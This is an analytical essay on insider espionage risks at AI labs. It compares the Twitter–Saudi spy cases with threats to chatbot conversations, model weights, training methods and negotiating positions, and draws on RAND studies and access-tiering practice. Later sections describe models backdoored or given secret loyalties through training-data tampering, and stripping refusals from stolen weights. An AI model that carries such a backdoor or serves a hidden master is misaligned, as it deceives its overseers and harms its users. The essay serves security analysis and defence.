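Abouammo could look up a user's contact details in Profile Viewer without breaking into anything. The Justice Department alleged in 2019 that he and Alzabarah had both used their employee credentials.

An employee who wanted to know who was behind @mujtahidd might need to open only one record, which takes a few seconds and looks like ordinary work. An email address, a phone number, an IP address and a few login times come to a few hundred bytes, which a person could copy onto a scrap of paper.

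Alzabarah's alleged total suggests how much one employee in a job like his could view. Opening about 5,500 accounts by hand in an eight-hour day would have left him roughly five seconds for each, so a bulk search seems more likely. The Register (2019) reported the allegation as a leak of as many as 6,000 records to Saudi officials. But the FBI's figure was for users whose data he had viewed, and it doesn't establish how much reached those officials.

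The lookups left records, since the FBI could later list them by date and account. But at the time, it would have been hard to distinguish improper lookups from proper ones when the employee's job included lookups.

### The sizes compared

Most of what an insider at a lab might take is about as small, in bytes, as what the Twitter employees could see. The estimates below assume six bytes for an English word and its space, 500 words on a page and 150 words a minute in conversation. They cover only text, so pictures and sound would add to them.

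| Material | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| A training method stated in one sentence | 150 bytes |
| One account record | under 1 kilobyte |
| One chatbot conversation of 2,000 words | 12 kilobytes |
| 6,000 account records | under 6 megabytes |
| 2,000 pages of technical documents | 6 megabytes |
| Transcripts of 160 hours of meetings | 9 megabytes |
| 1,000 chatbot conversations | 12 megabytes |
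| Weights of a model with 1.05 trillion parameters | 1.05 terabytes |

The 2,000 pages correspond to the evidence at Ding's trial, and the 160 hours to the audio that prosecutors say they found on Alfozan's laptop. The last row describes a model the size of Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral. The estimate assumes one byte for each *parameter*, meaning each individual number in the model. Using two bytes per parameter would double the file size, and using half a byte would halve it but somewhat reduce the model's quality.

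Everything in the table except the weights would fit in an email attachment. The weights are nearly 90,000 times the size of the next largest item and about a billion times the size of an account record.

### User conversations

OpenAI stores user conversations on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and around the world. Users can reduce what an insider could find by deleting chats, which OpenAI removes within 30 days unless it has already separated them from the account or has to keep them for legal or security reasons.

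On its help page about consumer data, OpenAI gives four reasons why authorised staff and service providers may read what users write: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a customer or fix a fault, to handle a legal matter, and to improve the company's models (unless the user has opted out). Customer support is the closest counterpart to Abouammo's job, because a support worker starts with a particular customer and opens that customer's data. Abuse investigators and legal staff presumably also need to know whose account they are looking at, since they may have to suspend it or answer a court order about it.

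People who read conversations to improve a model don't need to know who wrote them. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, when users share their chats for training, the company removes the link to their user ID before anyone reviews the text.

Anthropic also restricts this access to "a small number of personnel" who work on training. More generally, Anthropic writes that employees have no access to conversations by default, unless the user has agreed to share one as feedback or the company needs to review one to enforce its usage policy.

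Removing the link makes a targeted search much harder, because an insider who knew a dissident's email address couldn't use it to find the dissident's chats in the training data. He might still find them by searching the text, since people type their names, employers and home towns into chatbots. Anthropic says it will use tools to filter or obscure sensitive details, which should help. But an employee who enforces the usage policy probably needs to see which account a conversation came from, so the link may remain for the jobs that most resemble Abouammo's.

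Neither company's assurances reveal how many people have access. OpenAI refers to "a limited number" of authorised staff, and its help page sets no limit on how many conversations one person may open. After the arrests in 2019, Twitter told reporters that only "a limited group of trained and vetted employees" could see sensitive account information, according to Fortune (2019). Zatko later alleged that Twitter barely monitored insider threats. The labs may well be stricter than Twitter was, but an outsider can't establish that from the wording.

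Some people with access to users' content don't work for the lab. OpenAI sends selected portions of this content to service providers for safety work and for data annotation (labelling examples that help train or test a model). A government could therefore try to recruit a service provider's employee, whom the lab may know much less about than its own staff.

OpenAI says it monitors and logs all access to user content. A log would show which conversations an insider had opened, but not whether he had photographed them with his phone. User conversations closely fit the pattern seen at social media platforms, because staff have legitimate reasons to open private records, the records are small, and an improper lookup can pass for a proper one.

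### Model weights

Using a model and copying its weights require different kinds of access. An engineer can test a model by sending it questions, and the servers return only the answers. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, reports that most work with weights doesn't require the freedom to read the whole file. A lab can therefore make staff work through software that lets them use the weights without copying them. Twitter couldn't have separated use from disclosure this way, because a partnership manager who checked an email address had to see it.

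Some people need deeper access. RAND considered five settings in which a lab has to protect weights: training, research on trained models, internal use, public use and installation on another organisation's computers. In each, somebody has to load the weights onto machines and keep those machines running, so infrastructure engineers are more likely than product or support staff to be able to copy the weights. When another organisation runs the model on its own computers, some of the people who can copy the weights work outside the lab.

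In May 2025, Anthropic introduced a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3. It said it had more than 100 security controls, including a requirement that two people authorise access to model weights and a cap on the flow of data out of the systems that hold them. Under the two-person requirement, a single recruited employee should not be enough to gain access to the weights, but it isn't clear from the requirement how many employees could serve as one of the two.

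Anthropic designed these measures mainly against attackers who don't work for states, and described them in its report on the safeguards as protection against "non-state threat actors". They might also stop an insider working for a government, but Anthropic did not present them as sufficient for that.

Model weights are harder to steal unnoticed because the file is so large, which RAND argued makes unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent. A single user record is useful on its own, but a model generally won't work with half its weights missing. An insider must therefore move about a terabyte, either over a network that the lab may be watching or onto a storage device. A drive of that capacity fits in a pocket and would be easy to carry out of the building, but connecting it to the right server and copying the file unnoticed would be hard.

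These obstacles depend on the lab guarding every copy. RAND's list of attack routes includes additional, less secure copies of sensitive data, and a researcher who could download one of those would have a much easier task. Citing press reports about Meta and Mistral, RAND also counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which a leading model's weights leaked permanently.

Still, at a lab that follows these practices, weights are harder to steal than user data was at Twitter. A Twitter employee could obtain useful data in seconds with a tool he used for his job. Most employees at such a lab can't copy the weights at all, and the few who can would need to move an unusually large file, perhaps with a colleague's approval.

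### RAND's routes through people

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways an attacker could get closer to stealing model weights, in nine categories. Most exploit software, hardware or buildings. Five are classed as human intelligence, and three of these involve individual employees: bribery or persuasion, which produces recruited insiders; extortion, which produces compelled ones; and candidate placement, in which a government trains people and helps them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs. Because many employers look for similar qualities, the government can train these agents long before it chooses a target. The other two human intelligence methods work through the organisation itself, for example when an investor uses its stake to press for access.

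RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* gives each route a feasibility score for five classes of attacker. A score of 1 means up to a 20 percent chance of success, 2 means 20 to 40 percent, and so on up to 5, which means more than 80 percent. The table shortens the attacker definitions reprinted in RAND's follow-up study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026).

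| Attacker | Bribery or persuasion | Extortion | Placed candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with days to spend and up to $1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lone professional with weeks and up to $10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ten professionals with months and up to $1 million, or an insider | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Standard operation by a leading state: 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Top-priority operation by a leading state: 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

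On these scores, a well-funded criminal group can bribe or threaten an employee about as easily as a state can in a standard operation, but only states have a reasonable chance of placing a candidate. Evidence of a planted employee at a lab would therefore point to a government more strongly than evidence of a bribe would.

The scores do not measure how likely a lab is to lose its weights. RAND assumed that the target was an average technology company with only widely available security, and it counted any attack that brought the attacker closer to the weights as a success. Bribing an engineer to reveal a password could count, even if other defences stopped the theft. Labs with stronger security than the company RAND assumed should be harder targets.

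The scores are also rough summaries of opinion. RAND interviewed 32 experts, only two of whom specialised in insider threats, and their views on human intelligence varied widely. Most of the examples for these three routes are cases of spying on governments and armed forces, such as that of Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba while working in American intelligence. These cases show that the methods work, but they are weak evidence of how often they would work on software engineers.

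RAND treats insiders who act on their own initiative as attackers, so they don't appear among the routes. They share the third row with crime syndicates because RAND judged that defending against either would require a similar investment. An employee acting alone has far less money and expertise than a syndicate, but already has the access that a syndicate must obtain.

RAND also pointed out that a recruiter need not say whom he works for. He could tell an employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast that a leak would slow it down, or tell one who wants more openness that a leak would serve transparency. The employee could then help a government without knowing it. Abouammo knew he was dealing with a Saudi official's right-hand man, so his case offers little guidance on this kind of deception.

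### Algorithmic secrets

Algorithmic secrets, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call *algorithmic insights*, are much harder to confine to a guarded server. The same secret can be in code, an internal document, a chat message and the memory of whoever worked on it, so an insider who can't reach one version may be able to reach another.

Some of these secrets are short enough to memorize. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a well-known training technique, developers have people compare a model's answers, train a second model to predict their preferences, and use its scores to adjust the first. Researchers published the idea years ago, but while it was new, an employee could have leaked it from memory. Participants in RAND's 2026 study said that even the central idea behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, could have leaked through an overheard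 phone call or a conversation at a party.

Other secrets are too large to memorise. A custom system for training a model can run to tens of thousands of lines of code, and a one-sentence description would not let anyone rebuild it quickly. An insider who wanted the system would have to copy files, as Ding did with Google's designs. The files would take up only a few megabytes, so their size would give the lab little protection, but copying them would create a record that an investigator could find later.

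More people need access to algorithmic secrets than to weights. RAND observed in 2024 that researchers looking for improvements and engineers making models more efficient both need to know a model's architecture, its structure before training. It judged this information much easier to steal than weights, since it could be sent over a network or carried "in the mind of an engineer". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that technical support staff may need to know an algorithmic insight to implement it, and that executives may see it in a presentation.

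An employee can also reach more than his formal permissions allow. The 2026 study warns that internal AI tools, such as coding assistants with broad access to a company's code, might reveal restricted information to staff who aren't allowed to see it. Alfozan's alleged questions to Codex are a possible example, although prosecutors haven't publicly claimed that he got anything from it that he wasn't allowed to see. If a lab restricts employees' access to folders but lets an assistant read all of them, employees could get the restricted contents by asking the assistant.

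The 2026 study lists 44 attack routes, six of them specific to algorithmic insights. Two of the six rely directly on people: former employees who take knowledge with them, and *elicitation*, which means drawing information out of someone in a seemingly ordinary conversation. Three involve watching or listening, including reading a screen over somebody's shoulder. The sixth is tampering with training data so that a model later reveals insights.

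The study's 20 participants, specialists in AI research, safety, hardware and security, were most concerned about human intelligence, meaning spying that gets information from people. They thought even the weakest class of attacker could feasibly exploit former employees, whereas the 2024 study had given amateurs no more than a 20 percent chance of bribing someone. The difference makes sense because a person who wants to learn a method from a former employee may only need to ask the right question. These ratings are judgements rather than records of actual thefts, and the study doesn't estimate how often such questioning succeeds at labs.

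An employee who carries a secret out in his memory creates no log entry when he steals it. The lab may know that he opened a document or attended a presentation, but so did colleagues who leaked nothing. This is a serious difference from Twitter, where an insider had to open a record to learn what was in it. The employee most likely to remember a training method is one who helped develop it, and he would not need to look it up.

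### Conversations and commercial plans

Labs also have secrets that are never stored on a computer, or only as a few notes. Executives discuss prices, partnerships, product plans and negotiations with governments. The lowest offer a company would accept can be stated in one sentence, and everyone on the negotiating team has to know it. A lawyer, an assistant who prepares the papers and an engineer who answers a technical question may need to know it too.

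An employee invited to a meeting can take what he hears without leaving evidence, but one who isn't invited needs a device or a talkative colleague. Alfozan allegedly used a recorder, and according to Mint's *Links to Saudi royal family, plans to leave US* (2026), surveillance footage showed him near the conference room several times before OpenAI staff found it. A hidden recorder gives an insider an exact account of meetings he didn't attend, but investigators can find the device.

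His alleged method would have needed very little system access, since the recorder would have worked without any of OpenAI's user records or model files. He did need to be inside the building, which his job allowed, but a visitor or cleaner might have had the same opportunity. This form of theft therefore depends less on an employee's technical role than the others do.

RAND's two studies rate eavesdropping differently because they concern different assets. The 2024 study treated it as one possible step towards obtaining model weights, and estimated that a standard state operation would have a 60 to 80 percent chance of success with it and an amateur no more than 20 percent. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treated visual and audio surveillance as high priorities because a conversation or a screen could directly reveal a valuable insight. The same reasoning applies to a negotiating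 position, although the 2026 study does not cover such commercial secrets.

### Who meets the second condition

Twitter could in principle have listed everyone who could open @mujtahidd's record. A lab can make similar lists for user conversations and for weights. The list for conversations would include people in support, abuse investigation and legal work, whose access resembles Abouammo's. The list for weights should be shorter, and a person on it may still be unable to steal them. The argument's second condition remains a question about permissions for both assets, but it applies much better to conversations than to weights.

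A lab can't identify everyone who knows a training method or a negotiating position from a list of permissions, because people learn these things by doing their jobs, and some learn them by accident. Many of these employees don't meet the second condition if it requires access to a system. If it only requires a job in which they could learn the information, far more people at a lab meet it than the Twitter cases would suggest, including researchers who have never opened a user's conversation and could not copy a model's weights.

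## What a state gains from each kind of theft

The argument's third condition was that the government can use what the insider supplies. Almost any government can use the name behind an anonymous account, because it only needs police who can find the person. A stolen AI model is useful only to a government with the computers and engineers to run it.

### Names behind anonymous accounts

Abdulrahman al-Sadhan's family has blamed the Twitter breach for his imprisonment. He is evidently the aid worker whose sister testified at Abouammo's sentencing. While studying in the United States, he ran @sama7ti, an anonymous account that published cartoons and commentary about the Saudi royal family. He returned to Saudi Arabia in late 2014. On 12 March 2018 the secret police took him from his office at the Red Crescent, according to the family's complaint as summarised in *Al-Sadhan v. Twitter Inc* (US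 District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Prosecutors at his secret trial produced 200 printed tweets from the account. In April 2021 the court sentenced him to 20 years in prison, followed by a 20-year travel ban. He was still in custody in March 2026, without contact with his family, according to PEN America's *Abdulrahman Al-Sadhan*.

The family sued Twitter and Saudi Arabia in May 2023. They alleged that Abouammo and Alzabarah had revealed al-Sadhan's identity to the kingdom and that Twitter had known about it or ignored it. Judge Edward Chen dismissed the case against Twitter in February 2024. He ruled that the racketeering claims came too late, because the four-year limit began when the police seized al-Sadhan. The remaining claim relied on a statute that lets foreigners sue in American courts over serious breaches of international law. It failed because the complaint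 did not plausibly allege that Twitter had conspired with the kingdom. Saudi Arabia had not responded to the suit.

Chen did accept that al-Sadhan had standing, meaning a sufficient personal stake to bring the case, because on the facts alleged he would not have gone to prison if the two employees had not exposed him. But at that stage a judge must assume the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Twitter's data led the police to him. The printed tweets show that prosecutors had linked him to the account by 2021. They could have made the link through an informant or a seized phone, and Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023) calls the method "a mystery".

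Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident with asylum in Canada, also sued Twitter, and a magistrate judge found that he lacked standing. The kingdom had been persecuting him before anyone compromised his Twitter data, and his complaint didn't explain what further harm the breach had caused. An appeals court later ruled that he had sued too late, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Hack Suit by Saudi Dissident Gets Thrown Out on Appeal* (2024). The contrast between the two men suggests that account data is most valuable to a government when it supplies a name the police don't have and the person is somewhere they can make an arrest.

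### User conversations

A chatbot account can identify its user in the same way, but the conversations may reveal much more. Al-Sadhan's tweets were already public, so the government lacked only his name. Chatbot conversations are private, and in them people ask about leaving a country, draft articles they haven't published, and describe their health, religion and friends. Any of this could help the police of a repressive state, and some of it could be evidence in court.

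Conversations could also help a government find critics it has never heard of. A Twitter look-up starts with an account that has already drawn attention. An insider who could search conversations by subject might instead look for everyone who had asked how to organise a strike. That would expose people who had never said anything in public, although the insider would still need to link each conversation to a real person.

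Foreign buyers have been purchasing logs of chatbot conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts, to train their own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). A government with influence over one of these buyers could search the logs for names.

### What it takes to run stolen weights

A government that obtains model weights needs chips with enough memory to load them. A model with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up about 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200, a widely used AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1,128. The model would fit, with little memory left for the text it was processing. Two or three such servers could probably run it for a small team of analysts or hackers, and most intelligence services could afford them. Running thousands of copies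 at once would take a data centre.

The government also needs serving software, which loads the weights, runs each request through the model and returns the answer. Its engineers can adapt free programs written for published models if the stolen model has a similar design. If the design is unusual, their job will be much harder unless the insider also took the code.

Far more states could run one copy of a stolen model than could train its equal. China clearly has the chips, engineers and software to do so. Alibaba offers customers Qwen3-Max, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, describes as being on the scale of a trillion parameters. Saudi Arabia has money and its own AI company, Humain, so it could plausibly acquire whatever it lacked. A government with no suitable chips could rent some, but the owner of the machines might notice what was running on them.

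### The objection that theft adds little

A state that can run a stolen model can also run one downloaded for free. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The average gap on its index, which combines results from many tests, was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Several of the strongest open models come from Chinese companies, so China, the foreign state best equipped to run stolen weights, also has good models of its own.

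Open models may lag by more than four months. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with those on private tests, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. It concluded the true gap was almost twice as large as public tests suggested. But private testers often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting could make those models look worse than they are. For cyber abilities alone, the gap was six to seven months in October 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

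Rivals can also learn from a closed model without stealing it or using an insider. In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker one on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing it to Claude without permission. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

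In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI made a broader accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They named six Chinese companies and judged that the Chinese government was probably aware of their activities. The agencies wrote that distillation had significantly shortened the companies' development times and cut their costs. China rejects the accusations. At least one detail is also hard to explain. The advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic released that model on 29 September 2025.

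Nobody has published a good measurement of how much distillation helps. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called the gains "substantial" but could not quantify them precisely, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. He also said advanced chips still "very much matter". If distillation works as well as Klein and the agencies believe, the objection is stronger, because a rival can get much of what it wants by posing as a customer.

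### What only the weights provide

A distiller can collect only the answers that the lab's model will give. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, the distiller gets only a refusal. A state that steals the weights doesn't have this limitation. It can run the model without the lab's filters, monitoring and account bans. The tendency to refuse is partly in the weights themselves, but whoever has them can train the model further until it stops refusing.

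This matters more as the withheld abilities become more dangerous. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to rate dangerous abilities. Under the 2025 version of the framework, a model reached that level if it could either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or devise and carry out new attacks on such systems given only a broad goal. OpenAI said it would limit Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. A foreign intelligence service therefore couldn't obtain those abilities by subscribing, and would struggle to distil them from the public version.

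The rating is OpenAI's judgement of its own product. A government also doesn't need the best model to do damage. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open Chinese model, had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser. Mozilla had published the fixes but hadn't yet delivered them to users. Each attack cost about $1,000 to produce.

If open models stay six or seven months behind in cyber abilities, one should match Astra around March or April 2027. A hostile service that stole Astra's weights at launch would have had about half a year's lead over what it could download. That lead would be valuable for hacking, because an attack on an unknown flaw works until somebody finds and fixes the flaw, and the access gained can last longer. It would matter much less to a government that wanted AI for its hospitals or factories. The objection is therefore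 persuasive for most peaceful uses of a stolen model, but not for espionage and sabotage.

### Algorithmic secrets

A better training method is most valuable to an organisation that already has a lot of computing power. If the method halves the computation a model needs, a company with 10,000 chips gains the equivalent of another 10,000, while a company with 100 chips gains the equivalent of another 100. The supercomputer designs that Ding stole would be of little practical use to anyone without thousands of chips.

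China fits this description well. It has large AI companies and many engineers, but American export controls limit its access to the most advanced chips, so a method that saves computation partly makes up for the chips it can't buy. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5 and that OpenAI used about eleven times as many for GPT-5, though it labels the GPT-5 figure speculative. By these estimates, even if a stolen method doubled the value of Moonshot's computation, Moonshot would have the equivalent of less than a fifth of OpenAI's.

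If these estimates are roughly right, Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 with a small fraction of the computation. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on Epoch's index, against GPT-5's 150. Moonshot may have used its own inventions, published research, distillation or some mixture of them. A secret is worth less to a state whose companies would soon have found an equally good method themselves.

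A method can still be worth more than a single model, because a company can use it in every model it trains afterwards. A government without its own training programme would have to pass the method to a company or ally that had one.

### Negotiating positions

A foreign government that is bargaining with a lab can use what it overhears without any computers. Suppose a ministry would pay up to $3 billion for a partnership, and the lab would accept as little as $2 billion. Any price in between suits both sides, and normally neither knows the other's limit. If the ministry has overheard the lab's executives state theirs, it can offer slightly more than $2 billion and refuse to go higher, keeping almost all of the $1 billion that the two sides would otherwise have divided. It might also learn about the lab's deadlines, rival offers, or security conditions its executives would drop.

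The allegations against Alfozan would fit this sort of gain, although prosecutors have not publicly shown that any government received a recording. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors say OpenAI executives met government officials in the room around the time the recorder was installed there, according to Hindustan Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer, who planted bug in office, connected to Saudi Royal family*. Mint reported that investigators also found evidence that he may have planned to install more devices.

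The value of such recordings would depend on which conversations they captured. The Saudi government would learn little from a recording of a meeting its own officials attended, because they could report most of it themselves. It would learn much more from what the executives said before the officials arrived or after they left, or from a meeting with a competing government. Only a few governments are negotiating with a lab at any one time, so this information would be useful to far fewer governments than a dissident's name would be.

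### Altering a system

An insider can also help a government by changing what a system does. Jin allegedly used false evidence of rule-breaking to shut down Zoom meetings about the Tiananmen Square massacre, which would have helped the Chinese government silence discussion of it. A lab employee could similarly fabricate violations to close a critic's chatbot account. The harm would usually be smaller, because people don't use a chatbot account to gather, and the critic could switch to another company's product.

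Secretly changing the model itself could affect far more people. In the policy report *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) distinguish *sabotage*, which makes a model less capable, from *subversion*, which makes it serve the attacker. The mildest form of subversion they describe is a consistent political bias, which testers can find fairly easily by asking many political questions. A *backdoor* is harder to find because the model behaves normally until it meets a particular cue. A model with a *secret loyalty* would work for the attacker on its own initiative in many situations. Banerjee and Aarne think that backdoors are already feasible but that current models are not capable enough for secret loyalties.

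A government could use a backdoor to reach targets it couldn't easily reach one at a time. Banerjee and Aarne imagine a coding model that inserts subtle flaws only when it recognises American software projects. Banks, defence contractors and government agencies would then install the flawed code themselves. The attack would become more valuable as more of these organisations relied on the same few models.

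Insiders have an advantage here over outsiders. An outsider can put harmful examples on public websites and hope that a lab trains on them, but can't control whether the lab filters them out. Much of the data used later in training to refine a model is private, so an attacker generally needs inside access to alter it. An insider could also learn how the lab screens the data.

There is much less evidence that states do this than that it is possible. Banerjee and Aarne write that attacks of this kind are already happening, but their example is an independent security researcher who got around the restrictions on a DeepSeek model by planting text in public code repositories. They also cite an experiment in which Anthropic researchers planted backdoors using just 250 documents, but the largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than a trillion-parameter model. Banerjee and Aarne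 rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely, but these ratings are their own judgements.

### What a company can still do after a theft

A company that discovers an insider can cut off his access the same day, but it can't take back the names he has already given to a government. It may still be able to warn the people named before the police act. Twitter emailed a small group of users on 11 December 2015 to say that state-sponsored actors might have targeted their accounts. The police took al-Sadhan 27 months later. He says he never received or saw the email. It might not have alarmed him if he had, because Twitter named no country and said it had no evidence that anyone had obtained account information. A more specific warning could have persuaded an exposed user abroad to stay there, or given one already in Saudi Arabia a chance to leave.

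Warning the people affected is harder after a theft of conversations, because users write about other people as well as themselves. A lab can email the account holder, but it may have no way to reach a friend whose plans the user described.

A lab cannot recover control of stolen weights by changing passwords or closing accounts, because the model runs on the thief's machines. The lab can still limit the damage by using its own copy to look for software flaws that the stolen one might find, and getting them fixed first. Distillation is easier to interrupt because the distiller needs continued access to the lab's model. The lab can ban the accounts, and the three American agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers to make the collected data less useful. Neither measure affects good answers that the distiller has already saved.

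A lab can't recover an algorithmic secret either, but it can keep using the method. It has lost only exclusive use, which it might soon have lost anyway to another company that made the same discovery. A court can order a thief to pay compensation, as Chhabria did in Ding's case, but an American court would struggle to stop a company in China from using the secret.

The theft of a negotiating position is the easiest of these losses to contain if the lab discovers it before signing. The lab can withdraw its offer, change its limits and restart talks, which leaves the stolen information of little use. After signing, the lab may be bound by the bad terms unless it can prove what happened.

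A lab that discovers tampering can go back to an earlier saved version of the model if it can work out when the tampering began. The work that customers have already done with the altered model is harder to correct. In Banerjee and Aarne's imagined attack, the lab discovers the problem after nine months, and its customers have to rewrite years' worth of software because they can't tell which parts are safe.

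## Limiting access by role

A lab can't take back most of what an insider gives away, so it has good reason to limit what each employee can reach. The usual method is *access tiering*, which gives each role only the access its work requires and sets stricter conditions for more sensitive material. Tiering protects model weights much better than it protects ideas.

### Five steps

A company first sorts what it holds by how much harm a theft would do. A lab might put published papers in the lowest tier, everyday code in a middle one, and user conversations and model weights at the top. Sorting the models is hard because a lab keeps many versions of each. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, recommends that companies list every model they use internally and work out which ones need extra protection. Some internal models are "helpful-only" versions that staff use for safety tests and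 research. These have no built-in safeguards, so a thief wouldn't need to retrain them to stop them refusing requests.

The company then grants access by role. A customer support worker can open the account of a customer who has asked for help, but can't access the weights. An engineer who runs the training servers can reach the weights but has no legitimate reason to read anyone's conversations.

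Next, the company requires a reason for each use. Before opening a conversation, the support worker enters the number of the customer's request, and the software checks that the request exists and came from that customer. Without this check, an employee could enter any reason.

Access also expires. The support worker's permission might last an hour and the engineer's until the end of a project. Then they have to ask again. Expiry stops people from accumulating permissions as they change jobs.

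The company also requires a second authorised person to approve a few actions, such as copying weights or widening somebody's access (a *two-person rule*).

These steps would have hindered Alzabarah more than Abouammo. Limiting access by role would have shut Alzabarah out, and expiry would have removed any old permission he had kept. Abouammo, whose job included looking up accounts, could have given a true reason for opening each of the two accounts once, because Binasaker had written to him about both. He would have found it harder to justify looking at @mujtahidd on seven separate days. If his access had ended when he dealt with the complaint, he would have needed a new excuse each time he looked again.

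The two-person rule works only if the second person is independent of the first. Suppose one employee in 500 would help a foreign government. If the company picks the approver at random, an insider has about a one in 500 chance of getting another insider. If he can choose the approver himself, he'll choose an accomplice, or a busy friend who approves things without reading them. Insiders can also be connected to each other, as at Twitter, where Abouammo introduced Alzabarah to Binasaker, which gave Binasaker a second contact in the company.

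### The FTC's orders and Twitter's record

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, had objected to loose access at Twitter years before Abouammo looked up any users. It alleged that Twitter had promised users privacy without reasonable safeguards. One missing safeguard was a limit on employees' access to private user information based on what their jobs required, according to a 2022 Department of Justice complaint that recounts the earlier case. The FTC linked Twitter's failings to two data breaches.

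Twitter settled, and the FTC finalised its order in March 2011 (Wilson and Phillips, 2022). The order barred Twitter from misrepresenting how well it protected private information, and required a security programme with regular reviews by an outside assessor. The order was in force when Abouammo looked up @mujtahidd, and when Alzabarah allegedly viewed about 5,500 accounts in a single day. A legal duty to run a security programme evidently didn't ensure that someone would stop an engineer from doing that.

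The 2022 settlement arose from a different complaint, that Twitter had deceptively used its users' email addresses and phone numbers. The company had said in 2019 that it shared them with advertisers "unintentionally". Twitter agreed to pay $150 million, run a comprehensive privacy and security programme and limit employees' access to users' personal data, according to Axios' *Twitter to pay $150M for violating FTC privacy order* (2022). The FTC was still seeking limits on staff access 11 years after its first order. But the case concerned advertising, so the settlement is weak evidence of how many employees had too much access at the time.

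Zatko alleged in 2022 that about half of Twitter's staff, mainly engineers, could reach the live systems and the user data on them. Twitter replied that it managed access through background checks, access controls and monitoring. If Zatko was right, restricting a tool like Profile Viewer would have solved only a small part of the problem, because thousands of engineers could have reached the same data without it.

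Public evidence that the later limits worked comes mainly from one episode. In December 2022 Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter that October, told staff to give outside journalists full access to its systems. Security employees feared that this would breach the FTC's order, so colleagues searched the systems on the journalists' behalf instead, according to a letter that the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, sent to Congress in 2024. The order seems to have given employees grounds to resist Musk's instruction. But his request was open and unusual, so the episode doesn't show that the limits would stop a recruited insider, whose requests look routine.

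### What the labs have announced

Anthropic has described its access tiers in more detail than most labs. In 2025 it said it would introduce "multiple clearance levels" for employees and "per-role permission sets" to decide who could see sensitive data, NBC Los Angeles reported. Its ASL-3 safeguards followed that May, with two-person approval for access to weights and a cap on outgoing data. By February 2026 it was also using *binary allowlisting*, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, which draws on a risk report by the company. Allowlisting lets a computer run only approved programs, making it harder for an insider to install their own copying software.

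Access tiers for employees don't help much if a contractor can bypass them. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used an outside contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected users. The group reportedly got in on the day of the limited release. Reaching a model is not the same as copying its weights, but the contractor's access should have had the same conditions as an employee's.

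OpenAI restricts access within its offices as well as on its computers. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that the company uses turnstiles and "tented spaces", and keeps private meeting rooms in a separate area from public ones, with different access rules. The newspaper had reported in 2025 that OpenAI put some projects in "tents", so staff had to check whether a colleague belonged to a project before discussing it. Project tents can protect ideas by limiting how many people hear them, which file permissions can't do.

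A tent won't protect a conversation if someone has left a recorder inside it. OpenAI staff found a recorder in a conference room that Alfozan, who has pleaded not guilty, allegedly had no authority to enter. It isn't clear which of the office barriers existed at the time. Anthropic's 2025 plans included sweeping its offices for hidden devices.

Constantin reports that Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building in Menlo Park that other employees can't enter, and that even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. This keeps casual visitors away from the research, but it wouldn't stop a researcher recruited by a state who already works in the building.

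Google DeepMind's policy, the Frontier Safety Framework, matches security to what a model can do. Its February 2025 version used RAND's scale of security levels, recommending level 2 for models with certain dangerous cyber abilities and level 4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND defines each level by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop, then lists measures that experts thought such a system would need at a minimum. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

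| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Staff get only the access they need; logins require more than a password |
| 2 | Professionals making moderate or untargeted attempts | Weights stay on servers; the company logs all sensitive actions |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Few people can reach the weights, and only through software that hinders copying; several people approve sensitive actions |
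| 4 | Standard operations by leading states | Hardware caps the rate at which data can leave; nobody may bring devices near the machines that hold the weights |
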